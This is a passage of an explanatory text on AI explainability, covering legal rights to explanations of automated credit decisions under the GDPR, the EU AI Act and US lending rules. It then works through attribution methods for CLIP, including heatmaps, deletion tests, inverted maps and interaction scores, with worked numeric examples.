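| Model maker | What in the model produced it? | Every weight and activation | What most of the activations mean, and who repaid |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the system treat people lawfully? | Test results on many applications, and documents the companies hand over | Usually, what happens inside the model |

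If the vendor had chosen a model with published weights, it could also have read the model's activations. That would have helped a specialist, but it would not have given Mara a reason she could use.

The bank can still learn a lot by editing her application and scoring it again. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the bank averages the scores from 20 runs of each version.

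| Edit to Mara's application | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Income of €2,300 a month instead of €2,100 | 56 |
| No overdraft in March | 62 |
| "Freelance designer" changed to "designer" | 61 |
| Address moved to the next district | 61 |

These are *counterfactual* explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the result. The bank could truthfully tell Mara that she would have got the loan without the overdraft. She would also have got it at another address, but she can't learn that from the letter if the bank leaves it out.

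The bank also can't tell from the scores why the address matters. The language model may have learned to associate the district with poverty during training, or the vendor's prompt may contain an instruction about local house prices. The vendor could find out by deleting the instruction and running the test again, but the bank can't, because it has never seen the prompt. An auditor would want to repeat the edit on thousands of applications, since the effect on Mara's score might be specific to her file. The overdraft result may also be misleading, because deleting an overdraft leaves a statement whose balances no longer add up, and the model might be responding to that.

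### What Mara can demand under European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22(3), they can generally also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

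The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed that she had very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

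An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, recognised a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

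The words "actually applied" make this a right to a faithful explanation. But the court's example, a counterfactual, requires only inputs and outputs, so the bank could produce one for Mara without looking inside the language model. The judgment doesn't specify which counterfactuals the bank must report. A letter that mentioned the overdraft but omitted the address would be hard to reconcile with "actually applied", but Mara would have to suspect the omission before she could challenge it.

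A company can't refuse just by citing trade secrets. It must give the material it wants to protect to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. Such a review may help Mara more than a longer letter would, because a court could see all the bank's test results.

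Banks also can't avoid these rules by buying the score from another company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, summarises an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give somebody a contract. The vendor may then owe Mara an explanation directly. If the vendor only processes data on the bank's instructions, the duty falls on the bank, which would have to get the necessary information from the vendor by contract.

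### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties at each step from the model maker to Mara. At the first step, Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must include the intended tasks, the architecture, the number of parameters, the input formats and the type and origin of the training data. The vendor would learn more from this than OpenAI published about GPT-3's successors, but it would not explain any particular score. Makers can withhold trade secrets, and the duty does not apply to freely licensed models with published weights unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

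Article 13 covers what the vendor must provide to the bank. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A vendor could argue that its product has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. It would still have to show that the bank can interpret an output of 54 that comes with no explanation.

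Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article also applies when a loan officer makes the decision based on the score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would probably govern Mara's fully automatic refusal. Explaining the system's role means, for instance, saying whether the score decided the outcome or was one of several considerations. None of this requires the bank to describe the model's internal computation.

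Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the start dates for these duties, as changed by the amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Makers of general-purpose models have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, will apply to credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

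It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act originally set its start for 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk now starts in December 2027, so a bank could argue that the right to an explanation does not cover its credit scoring before then.

Another exception may matter more. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the Act's requirements start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor launches its product in 2027 and replaces the language model in 2028, somebody will have to decide whether that is a significant change. This question will come up often because OpenAI retires its models quickly.

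Article 86 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, recruitment and education. Medical devices fall under a separate annex, so a patient whom the X-ray classifier misdiagnosed, unlike a borrower, would have no right to an explanation under this article.

### What an American lender must tell her

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to "indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling Mara that she failed to reach the qualifying score would not be enough.

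In its official comments on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*), the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out any principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that Mara had lived at her address for too short a time. It must name a factor, such as the age of her car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

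The comments also describe two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an ordinary scorecard with a pass mark of 60 had rejected Mara.

| Factor | Mara | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Repayment history | 15 | 22 | 23 |
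| Length of residence | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 72 |

Mara is 7 points behind applicants who barely passed on repayment history and only 2 behind on income, so repayment history lost her the most. Compared with everyone, she lost the most on income, where she is 9 points behind. Both answers are correct, so even with a completely transparent scorecard, "the main reason" depends on whom the applicant is compared with.

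This is much harder with a language model, because it doesn't assign points to factors. A statement with 400 transactions contains thousands of details that might have affected the score, and the bank can't edit each one to see whether the score changes. If the bank asks the model for its reasons, the answer may be plausible but not reflect how the model produced the score.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. CFPB Circular 2023-03 later warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form if it was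 not the real one.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew together in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons: the agency wanted guidance only where it reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement and so had little need for guidance, and nobody had good grounds to rely on documents that were generally not binding. He called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

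The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons, and the circulars' main conclusion followed fairly directly from the Act and Regulation B. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, but the federal regulator is now less likely to act on them. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. Its content is so close to that of the 2022 circular that the number may be a mistake, and a lender should look for the regulator's own text before relying on the reported circular.

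*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes to the regulation in force since 21 July 2026, none of them about notices of refusal. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. If the model marks down Mara's district and most of its residents belong to one ethnic group, figures on who gets refused will therefore carry less weight under the regulation, and evidence of what the lender's system used, and why, will matter more. Examiners still look at models, and the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* notes that the updated examination procedures retain a section on the risks of models.

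The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit but not hiring, so Americans can't use it to demand reasons when a language model rejects them for a job.

### Whether explanation is the right demand

Perhaps the bank should not use a language model at all. Cynthia Rudin (2019) makes this kind of argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in.

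Rudin also disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity. With structured data, such as income and repayment history, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

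This argument is strong in Mara's case. Most of what matters in a loan application fits in a table, so the vendor should have to show that its language model predicts repayment better than a scorecard does. The argument is weaker for X-rays and free text, since a pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin replies that networks can compare parts of an image with typical examples and show those examples as their reasons. But such a network still has to learn what counts as similar, and it might rely on printed annotations, as PubMedCLIP did.

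People also use pretrained models because they lack the data or money to train their own. Baxter and Germani say poor explainability is a reason to avoid foundation models, but they also list the benefits researchers would lose, including the ability to get results with fewer labelled images and less technical work. They think these benefits matter especially in low- and middle-income countries, where difficult research may not happen at all. A hospital with 300 labelled scans, for example, may have no interpretable model good enough to use.

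Others accept black boxes and would rather test them than explain them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century with good evidence that it worked but without knowing how. Because convincing medical theories have often been wrong, London would first ask how accurate and reliable a system is for a specific task. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply similar reasoning to heatmaps in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heatmap can show that a region of the lung mattered, but not which feature of it did, and the doctor probably assumes it was whatever a good doctor would have noticed there. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, and see explanation methods as more useful for developing and auditing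 systems than for justifying individual decisions.

Testing would have exposed the flaw in the COVID classifier, but some errors survive a test on new patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but sending them home because of the model's prediction could have killed them. The team rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing. A test on further patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. Defenders of validation can fairly answer that this would have been the wrong test. The model predicted deaths under existing care,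 and nobody had tested whether using it to choose the care would save lives. Even so, the team noticed the problem because they could read the model.

Validation is also harder for a bank than for a hospital. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its accuracy figures are poor evidence about the people it refuses, such as Mara. Mara and the bank may also disagree about what a fair decision is, whereas a patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis. Even if the model were right 95% of the time, she would need to know whether it had used a wrong figure from her file. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to heatmaps doesn't apply to a request like that, because the request concerns facts she can check.

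Section 4.11.4 of the Stanford report on foundation models warns that the powerful companies deploying most of these models can exaggerate small advances in interpretability to keep using systems that remain opaque. Interpretability research can also concentrate knowledge of the models in the companies that already control them, because many methods need the weights or the training data. The report calls interpretability work a double-edged sword and compares its concern with Rudin's plea.

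In response, the report considers who will be able to use the methods. Since companies are deploying the models anyway, methods open to everyone could help people affected by a system to investigate it, contest its decisions or refuse its use. The report also says researchers should stay open to the possibility that these models can't be made interpretable, which would be a reason to discourage their use or regulate them more strictly.

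The bank's letter to Mara could provide the kind of cover the report describes. It names the overdraft and makes the refusal look well understood, but leaves out the effect of her address. She could test the letter if the bank let her submit edited applications and see the scores. The bank has a reason to object, because applicants could use the same access to find wording that gets a loan approved. An auditor with that access could run the test for her without sharing the results with other applicants.

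## Which parts of an image and a caption produce a CLIP match

Mara's bank could only edit her application and watch the score change. CLIP's weights are published, so researchers can also compute gradients and read activations. Most explanations of CLIP use this access to produce an *attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The output is usually a similarity score. A heatmap is an attribution drawn over an image.

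### Building a heatmap from gradients

CLIP's vision transformer turns each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, the *patch token*. The ViT-B/16 version uses 196 patches in 14 rows of 14, and ViT-B/32 uses 49 larger ones. The encoder adds one more list, the *class token*, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In each layer, a step called *attention* lets every token collect information from the others. After the last layer, CLIP turns the class token into the image embedding and discards the patch tokens. A patch can therefore affect the similarity score only through information that reaches the class token.

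Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, build a heatmap from the last of these transfers. In the last layer, the class token receives

o = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers that patch i offers, called its *value*, and aᵢ is the weight the patch gets. To find the weights, CLIP multiplies a *query* from the class token with a *key* from each patch and applies a softmax. Zhao and colleagues then compute wₖ, the gradient of the similarity score with respect to entry k of o. The score of patch i in the heatmap is

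Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ Σₖ wₖ vᵢₖ)

Suppose o has only two entries, with gradients 0.5 and −0.2. A patch with the value (0.4, 0.1) and λ = 1 gets 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A patch with the value (0.1, 0.5) and λ = 0.5 gets 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.025, and the heatmap shows 0 because the result is negative.

For λᵢ, Zhao and colleagues use the products of query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the attention weight aᵢ. CLIP's softmax gives almost all the attention weight to very few patches, which would leave the heatmap nearly empty. They also run the attention step as a single calculation, whereas CLIP splits it into 12 parallel ones. Both changes make the heatmap easier to read, but it now describes a slightly different computation from the one that produced the score, and its numbers no longer add up to any part of that score. Tests are needed to determine whether the heatmap is still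 faithful.

The same formula scores each word in the caption, using the end-of-text token in place of the class token. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images because adding earlier layers made the heatmaps less faithful. The last eight layers worked best for text.

The resulting maps depend on the caption in sensible ways. "Holding" highlights a person's hands in one photograph, and "standing" highlights the legs in another. For a photograph of a banana, the map is brightest on the yellow surface, but for a pencil sketch of one, which has no colour, it follows the curve.

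### Testing a heatmap by removing what it highlights

The *deletion* test removes an image's pixels from brightest to dimmest in the heatmap and records the model's performance after each step. If the heatmap marks the pixels that matter, performance falls fast, so a low average is good. The *insertion* test adds the pixels in the same order, and a high average is good. In the *pointing game*, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest point lies on the object named in the caption.

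Zhao and colleagues compared eight methods on CLIP with ViT-B/16. For the deletion and insertion tests, they used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with each image's true class name as the caption. Each test changed 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, so it covered half of each image. The percentages for these two tests are CLIP's accuracy averaged over the steps.

| Method | What it uses to score a patch | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per image |
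|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention in the last layer | 38.3% | 24.9% | 12.2% | 0.01 |
| Rollout | Attention combined across layers | 40.8% | 28.0% | 13.8% | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | Patch tokens and gradients | 34.2% | 26.8% | 18.5% | 0.01 |
| M2IB | A search for the information the match needs | 36.3% | 33.5% | 26.4% | 0.58 |
| GAME | Attention and gradients across layers | 33.6% | 36.1% | 47.1% | 0.02 |
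| MaskCLIP | Cosine between the caption and the patch's value | 28.5% | 33.4% | 40.4% | 0.01 |
| CLIP Surgery | Cosine between caption and patch, with altered attention | 31.2% | 38.3% | 57.6% | 2.94 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Values and gradients | 24.6% | 38.4% | 89.0% | 0.02 |

Raw attention and rollout ignore the caption, so they give the same map for "dog" and "bicycle". They and two of the other methods did worse on insertion than on deletion, so CLIP recognised more images without the highlighted pixels than with them. Grad-ECLIP did best overall, although its lead over CLIP Surgery on insertion was not statistically significant. CLIP Surgery highlights the whole object almost uniformly, which works well enough for insertion but doesn't show which pixels matter most and should be deleted first.

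The pointing game measures plausibility. A faithful heatmap of the archivist's harbour postcard would be brightest on the word PORT, which would count as a miss because the word is not a harbour. Zhao and colleagues express the same reservation about their localisation tests. Deletion and insertion come closer to measuring faithfulness, but a hole in an image can itself change the score, as the archivist's grey rectangle could. Scattered holes may also disturb the model more than one solid hole of the same total area, which would favour some heatmap shapes over others.

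### The dispute over inverted maps

An even simpler method makes a heatmap without gradients. It takes the patch tokens that CLIP normally discards, treats each as if it were the class token, and computes its cosine similarity with the caption's embedding. The same technique applied to language models is known as the logit lens. For a photograph of a dog and the caption "a photo of a dog", the patches showing the dog should score highest.

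Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that the image patches showing the object named in the caption tend to score lowest. CLIP's maps highlighted the background, along with bright spots in unrelated places. Li and colleagues attributed this to the attention step. CLIP uses different learned weights to make queries, keys and values, and nothing in its training requires a patch showing part of a dog to attend to other patches showing the dog. When they measured attention, they found that patches attended mostly to regions with a different meaning.

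Their method, CLIP Surgery, changes how CLIP processes an image without retraining it. It adds a second path alongside the original one. In the attention step on this path, values are compared with values, so each patch collects information mainly from patches similar to itself. The second path also skips the *feed-forward* steps, which process each token separately after attention, because Li and colleagues had found that the output of the last such step was further from the correct caption than typical wrong captions were. Similar bright spots appear even when the caption is an empty string, so to remove them, they estimated what the maps for different captions have in common and subtracted it. The corrected maps matched the outlines of objects better by 22% to 36% on average, depending on the encoder.

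Li and colleagues say that their method explains the original CLIP because it adds no training and no new weights. But the original CLIP never uses the altered path to compute a similarity score, so a map from that path can show very accurately where the dog is while explaining poorly why the photograph scored 0.27. Zhao and colleagues object that such maps use only the forward computation, so the features they highlight may not have affected the result.

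Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, questioned whether the maps needed correcting. For each image in a large collection with outlined objects, they compared the average score of the object's patches with that of the background patches. The object scored higher in only 2.0% of images in CLIP with ViT-B/16, compared with 98.4% in a standard ViT-B/16 classifier trained on labelled images.

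| Model | Images where the object outscores the background |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 classifier | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 classifier | 1.4% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |

Every CLIP-type model tested produced inverted maps, but so did four of the classifiers, and these classified images accurately. Two of the four were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of the training procedure that favours weights that can change slightly without doing much harm. CLIP's softmax over the batch can't be the whole cause, because SigLIP's loss has no such softmax and its maps were inverted too. Even within one model, DINOv2-L/14, the second-to-last layer's maps were inverted for animals but favoured neither object nor background for other things.

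Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images of a small object placed at random in noise. Changing the contrast between the object and the noise changed which pattern was more common. But two training runs on the same kind of data could develop opposite patterns if they started from different random weights.

They then proved that, in a one-layer toy transformer, weights that give identical, optimal outputs can produce either pattern. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an image has three patches. The object patch holds 3 units of evidence for "dog" and two background patches hold 1 unit each, so the correct total is 5. An attention step adds up the values the patches contribute and passes the sum to every token. Each patch token also keeps its own stored number.

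| | Stored in the patches | Attention multiplies by | Class token | Final patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 8, 6, 6 |
| Weights B | −3, −1, −1 | −1 | 5 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Weights C | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 5.03, 5.01, 5.01 |

All three sets of weights give the class token the same value, 5, so the training objective does not favor any of them. But a map of the final patch tokens highlights the object under weights A, the background under weights B, and almost nothing under weights C.

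An inverted map is therefore not evidence that CLIP recognises dogs by their surroundings, nor, for the same reason, is a map that highlights the dog evidence that the model relied on the dog, even if it comes from an ordinary, unaltered classifier. Correcting an inverted map makes it more plausible, and often more useful for finding objects, but does not show what produced the score. Finding that out requires removing the highlighted patches and measuring how the score changes.

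The theorem shows only what is possible in a toy model, not why CLIP ended up inverted, and Schaffer and colleagues studied only maps made without gradients. In the example, a map of what each patch *passes* to the class token would show 3, 1 and 1 with any of the three sets of weights. Grad-ECLIP measures something close to this, which may help explain why it does better in the deletion test, but that doesn't show it is immune to inversion.

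### A heatmap for something that is not in the picture

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the heatmap for "white horse" highlights a horse even when none of the horses in the photograph is white. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied this problem systematically in *Disentangling Hallucinations*. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, heatmaps for "sheep" highlighted the animals that were there.

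They trace it to the text embeddings. They compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet categories in pairs, and no two embeddings were at right angles. The average cosine was 0.59. The embedding of "sheep" therefore consists partly of the embedding of "dog":

t(sheep) = c · t(dog) + remainder

where c is the cosine between the two. Many heatmap methods are at least roughly linear in the text embedding, so the map for "sheep" contains c times the map for "dog". With Grad-CAM on CLIP, the heatmaps overlapped with the object's outline by 45% when the caption named the object, and still by 34% when it named something absent.

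Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing from the caption's embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, then computing the heatmap from what remains. When a language model wrote the list, the overlap for Grad-CAM rose to 51% for objects in the picture and stayed at 34% for absent ones, so the gap widened mainly because the maps for real objects improved.

The original map may be right if it is meant to explain the similarity score. They call it a hallucination, which assumes that it should show where the sheep is. The photograph of a dog in the first section scored 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf" largely because of the dog, so a heatmap for "wolf" that highlights the dog explains that score correctly. The purified map explains how the image would match an altered embedding that CLIP did not use.

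Explaining why CLIP scored an image higher for "dog" than for "wolf" requires a map of the difference between the two scores. In a linear method, this means subtracting one text embedding from the other, which cancels out whatever the two captions share. A bright heatmap doesn't show that the caption is true, because many programs rescale every map so that its highest point is fully bright, even if the similarity score is tiny.

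### The same image in two classifiers

Adding a linear layer to CLIP changes what a heatmap has to explain, even though the image embeddings stay the same. *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) compared heatmaps for zero-shot CLIP with heatmaps for a linear layer on a frozen CLIP encoder, which the paper calls fine-tuned CLIP. It used two datasets, one covering 196 car models and the other ten occupations.

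The heatmaps came from *meaningful perturbation*, which searches for a small, smooth region whose blurring lowers the model's output as much as possible. On images that both the zero-shot classifier and the linear layer got right, the zero-shot classifier's deletion scores were 18.52% better on cars and 5.44% better on occupations. Its heatmaps also highlighted lettering more often, such as a manufacturer's name, presumably because the caption contains that name. However, the linear layer was more accurate, classifying 78% of cars correctly compared with 59% for the zero-shot classifier.

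Agarwal concludes that explanations of zero-shot CLIP are more faithful, but the comparison is not quite fair. For the zero-shot classifier, the search lowered the similarity score with one caption. For the linear layer, it lowered a softmax probability, which also depends on all the other classes. Blurring a car's grille might leave its match with "Audi" almost unchanged and still halve the probability of "Audi" because the score for "BMW" has risen. The difference in deletion scores may come from the choice of output and not from the classifiers. Computing a softmax probability for both classifiers would have helped distinguish these two causes.

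In a second experiment, black rectangles covered the faces of 200 people pictured at work. With the linear layer, the heatmap's brightest area still fell on the rectangle in 20% of the women's pictures and 29% of the men's, compared with 13% and 21% for zero-shot CLIP. Agarwal suspects that the linear layer had learned to use the face as a sign of gender. A black rectangle is conspicuous anyway, so this explanation needs more evidence. Still, heatmaps checked for zero-shot CLIP are worth checking again after adding a layer.

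### Why a match needs scores for pairs

For the caption "a dog with a frisbee", a heatmap might highlight both the dog and the frisbee. It would look the same if CLIP had matched the word "dog" with the frisbee and "frisbee" with the dog, because the heatmap gives each patch a single score that doesn't show which word the patch matched. Scoring the words separately doesn't solve this, so an explanation needs a score for each pair of patch and word.

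BiLRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues used to find the printed annotations on X-rays, provides such scores for pairs of patches from two images. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and works backwards through the network. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic form of the rule, neuron i receives

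Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to j. The fractions for each j add up to 1, so relevance is divided up but not created or lost. BiLRP does this separately for each entry k of the embedding, in both images, and multiplies the results:

R(i, i′) = Σₖ Rᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ · R′ᵢ′⁽ᵏ⁾

If one entry of the embedding is 0.6 for the first X-ray and 0.5 for the second, it adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to their similarity. If a printed mark on the first X-ray contributes 0.5 of the 0.6, and a similar mark on the second contributes 0.4 of the 0.5, the pair of marks accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of that 0.30. Adding the contributions of all pairs of parts across all entries gives the total similarity.

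*Integrated Jacobians*, a method by Möller and colleagues, does something similar for an image and a caption. It starts from an uninformative reference for each, such as a blank image. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, state its formula, which in slightly different notation gives input number i of the image and input number j of the caption the score

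(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ( Σₖ Jₖᵢ Kₖⱼ ) · (yⱼ − uⱼ)

x and y are the image and caption as they enter the encoders, and r and u are the references. Jₖᵢ measures how fast entry k of the image embedding changes with xᵢ, averaged along a straight path from the reference to the real image, and Kₖⱼ does the same for the caption. The middle bracket is large when the patch and the word push the same embedding entries in the same direction. Summed over everything, the scores approximately equal the similarity score, provided that the references themselves match nothing.

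Shankar and colleagues applied this to pictures from a 1999 experiment on eye movements. People who see a boy, a cake and some toys and hear "the boy will eat" look at the cake before they hear the word "cake". In all four CLIP models tested, "eat" also shifted the scores towards the cake more than "move" did. The word "cake" at the end of the sentence can't have caused this, because CLIP's text encoder lets each word draw only on earlier words. Shankar and colleagues set negative scores to zero because Möller and colleagues consider them unreliable. That was reasonable for predicting where people look, but it discards the patches that counted against a match.

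### A game with two patches and two words

Both of those methods need gradients or activations. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which needs only the similarity scores of partly hidden inputs. It treats patches and words as players in a cooperative game, a concept from economics in which the players who take part earn a joint payoff that has to be divided fairly. Here a patch or word takes part when it is visible, and the payoff is the similarity score.

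The following invented game has four players: a patch showing a dog, a patch showing a frisbee, and the words "dog" and "frisbee". This gives 16 possible combinations of players. Scores are in hundredths, so 27 means 0.27.

| Visible patches | No words | "dog" | "frisbee" | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Dog patch | 11 | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| Frisbee patch | 11 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
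| Both patches | 12 | 21 | 17 | 27 |

The *Shapley value* of a player is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. If the dog patch comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 11, a contribution of 1. If it comes second, it contributes 9 after "dog" (12 to 21), −1 after "frisbee" (11 to 10) and 1 after the frisbee patch (11 to 12), or 3 on average. If it comes third, it contributes 5 on average, and if it comes last, it contributes 27 − 20 = 7. Its Shapley value is the average of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is 4. The other values are 3.5 for the frisbee patch, 6 for "dog" and 3.5 for "frisbee". The four values add up to 17, the difference between the full score of 27 and the score of 10 with everything hidden.

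The *Banzhaf value* ignores the order and averages the contribution over all combinations of the other players. The dog patch has eight such combinations, and its average contribution is again 4. The two values agree here because the game contains only effects of single players and of pairs. They can differ when three or more players have a joint effect. In the *weighted* Banzhaf value, each of the other players is visible with probability p, so a high p gives more weight to combinations in which most of the input is visible.

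None of these values shows what matched what. That takes an *interaction*, the part of a joint contribution that neither player makes alone. For the dog patch and the word "dog" it is

21 − 11 − 12 + 10 = 8

The calculation takes the score with both parts visible, subtracts the score with each part visible alone, and adds back the score with neither visible, because the two subtractions removed it twice.

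| | "dog" | "frisbee" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | +8 | −2 |
| Frisbee patch | −1 | +6 |

CLIP has matched each word with the right patch. The remaining effects are 1 for each patch alone, 2 for "dog", 1 for "frisbee" and 1 for the two words together.

A real similarity score is not an exact sum of single and paired effects, so FIxLIP looks for the closest approximation. It hides tokens at random, leaving each visible with probability p, and fits

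score ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

by least squares, where the sums run over the visible tokens and pairs. These eᵢⱼ are the *weighted Banzhaf interactions*. To get an ordinary heatmap, one adds to each eᵢ the sum of its interactions multiplied by p. In the example, the dog patch gets 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 with p = 0.5, and 5.2 with p = 0.7. Both numbers are correct, and they answer different questions, because an interaction counts for more when its partner is more likely to be visible.

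Baniecki and colleagues prefer weighted Banzhaf interactions to Shapley interactions because p is adjustable and because the Banzhaf interactions take less computation. With p = 0.7, most of the picture stays visible, which reduces the problem of masked images being unlike anything in the training data.

### What FIxLIP costs and what it finds

CLIP with ViT-B/16 and a caption of 30 tokens has 226 players and 25,425 pairs of players. Trying all 2²²⁶ combinations is impossible, so Baniecki and colleagues sampled 2²¹ of them, which gives about 2.1 million similarity scores for a single image and caption. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, this takes only 3,072 encodings: 2,048 partly hidden images and 1,024 partly hidden captions, with every image compared to every caption. The version with Shapley interactions could not use this shortcut and computed only 2¹⁷ (131,072) scores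 in about the same time. For large inputs, FIxLIP first picks the most important tokens, for instance 72, and computes only the 2,556 interactions among them. It is still much slower than a gradient method such as Grad-ECLIP.

On 1,000 images and captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, FIxLIP beat Grad-ECLIP and Integrated Jacobians in a version of the insertion and deletion tests that covers both patches and words. Integrated Jacobians did badly, probably because they only score patch-word pairs. In the example game, such pairs account for 11 of the 17 points, and a method that cannot represent the other 6 will misjudge which tokens matter. The tests also somewhat favor FIxLIP, since it fits its scores to partly hidden inputs, which the tests also use.

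The order changes in a pointing game for pairs, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) ran on CLIP and a large MetaCLIP 2 model in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Each image in the game joins four photographs of different objects, and its caption names one to four of those objects. The game measures the share of interaction scores with the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its own photograph and negative elsewhere. Random scores reach 0.25.

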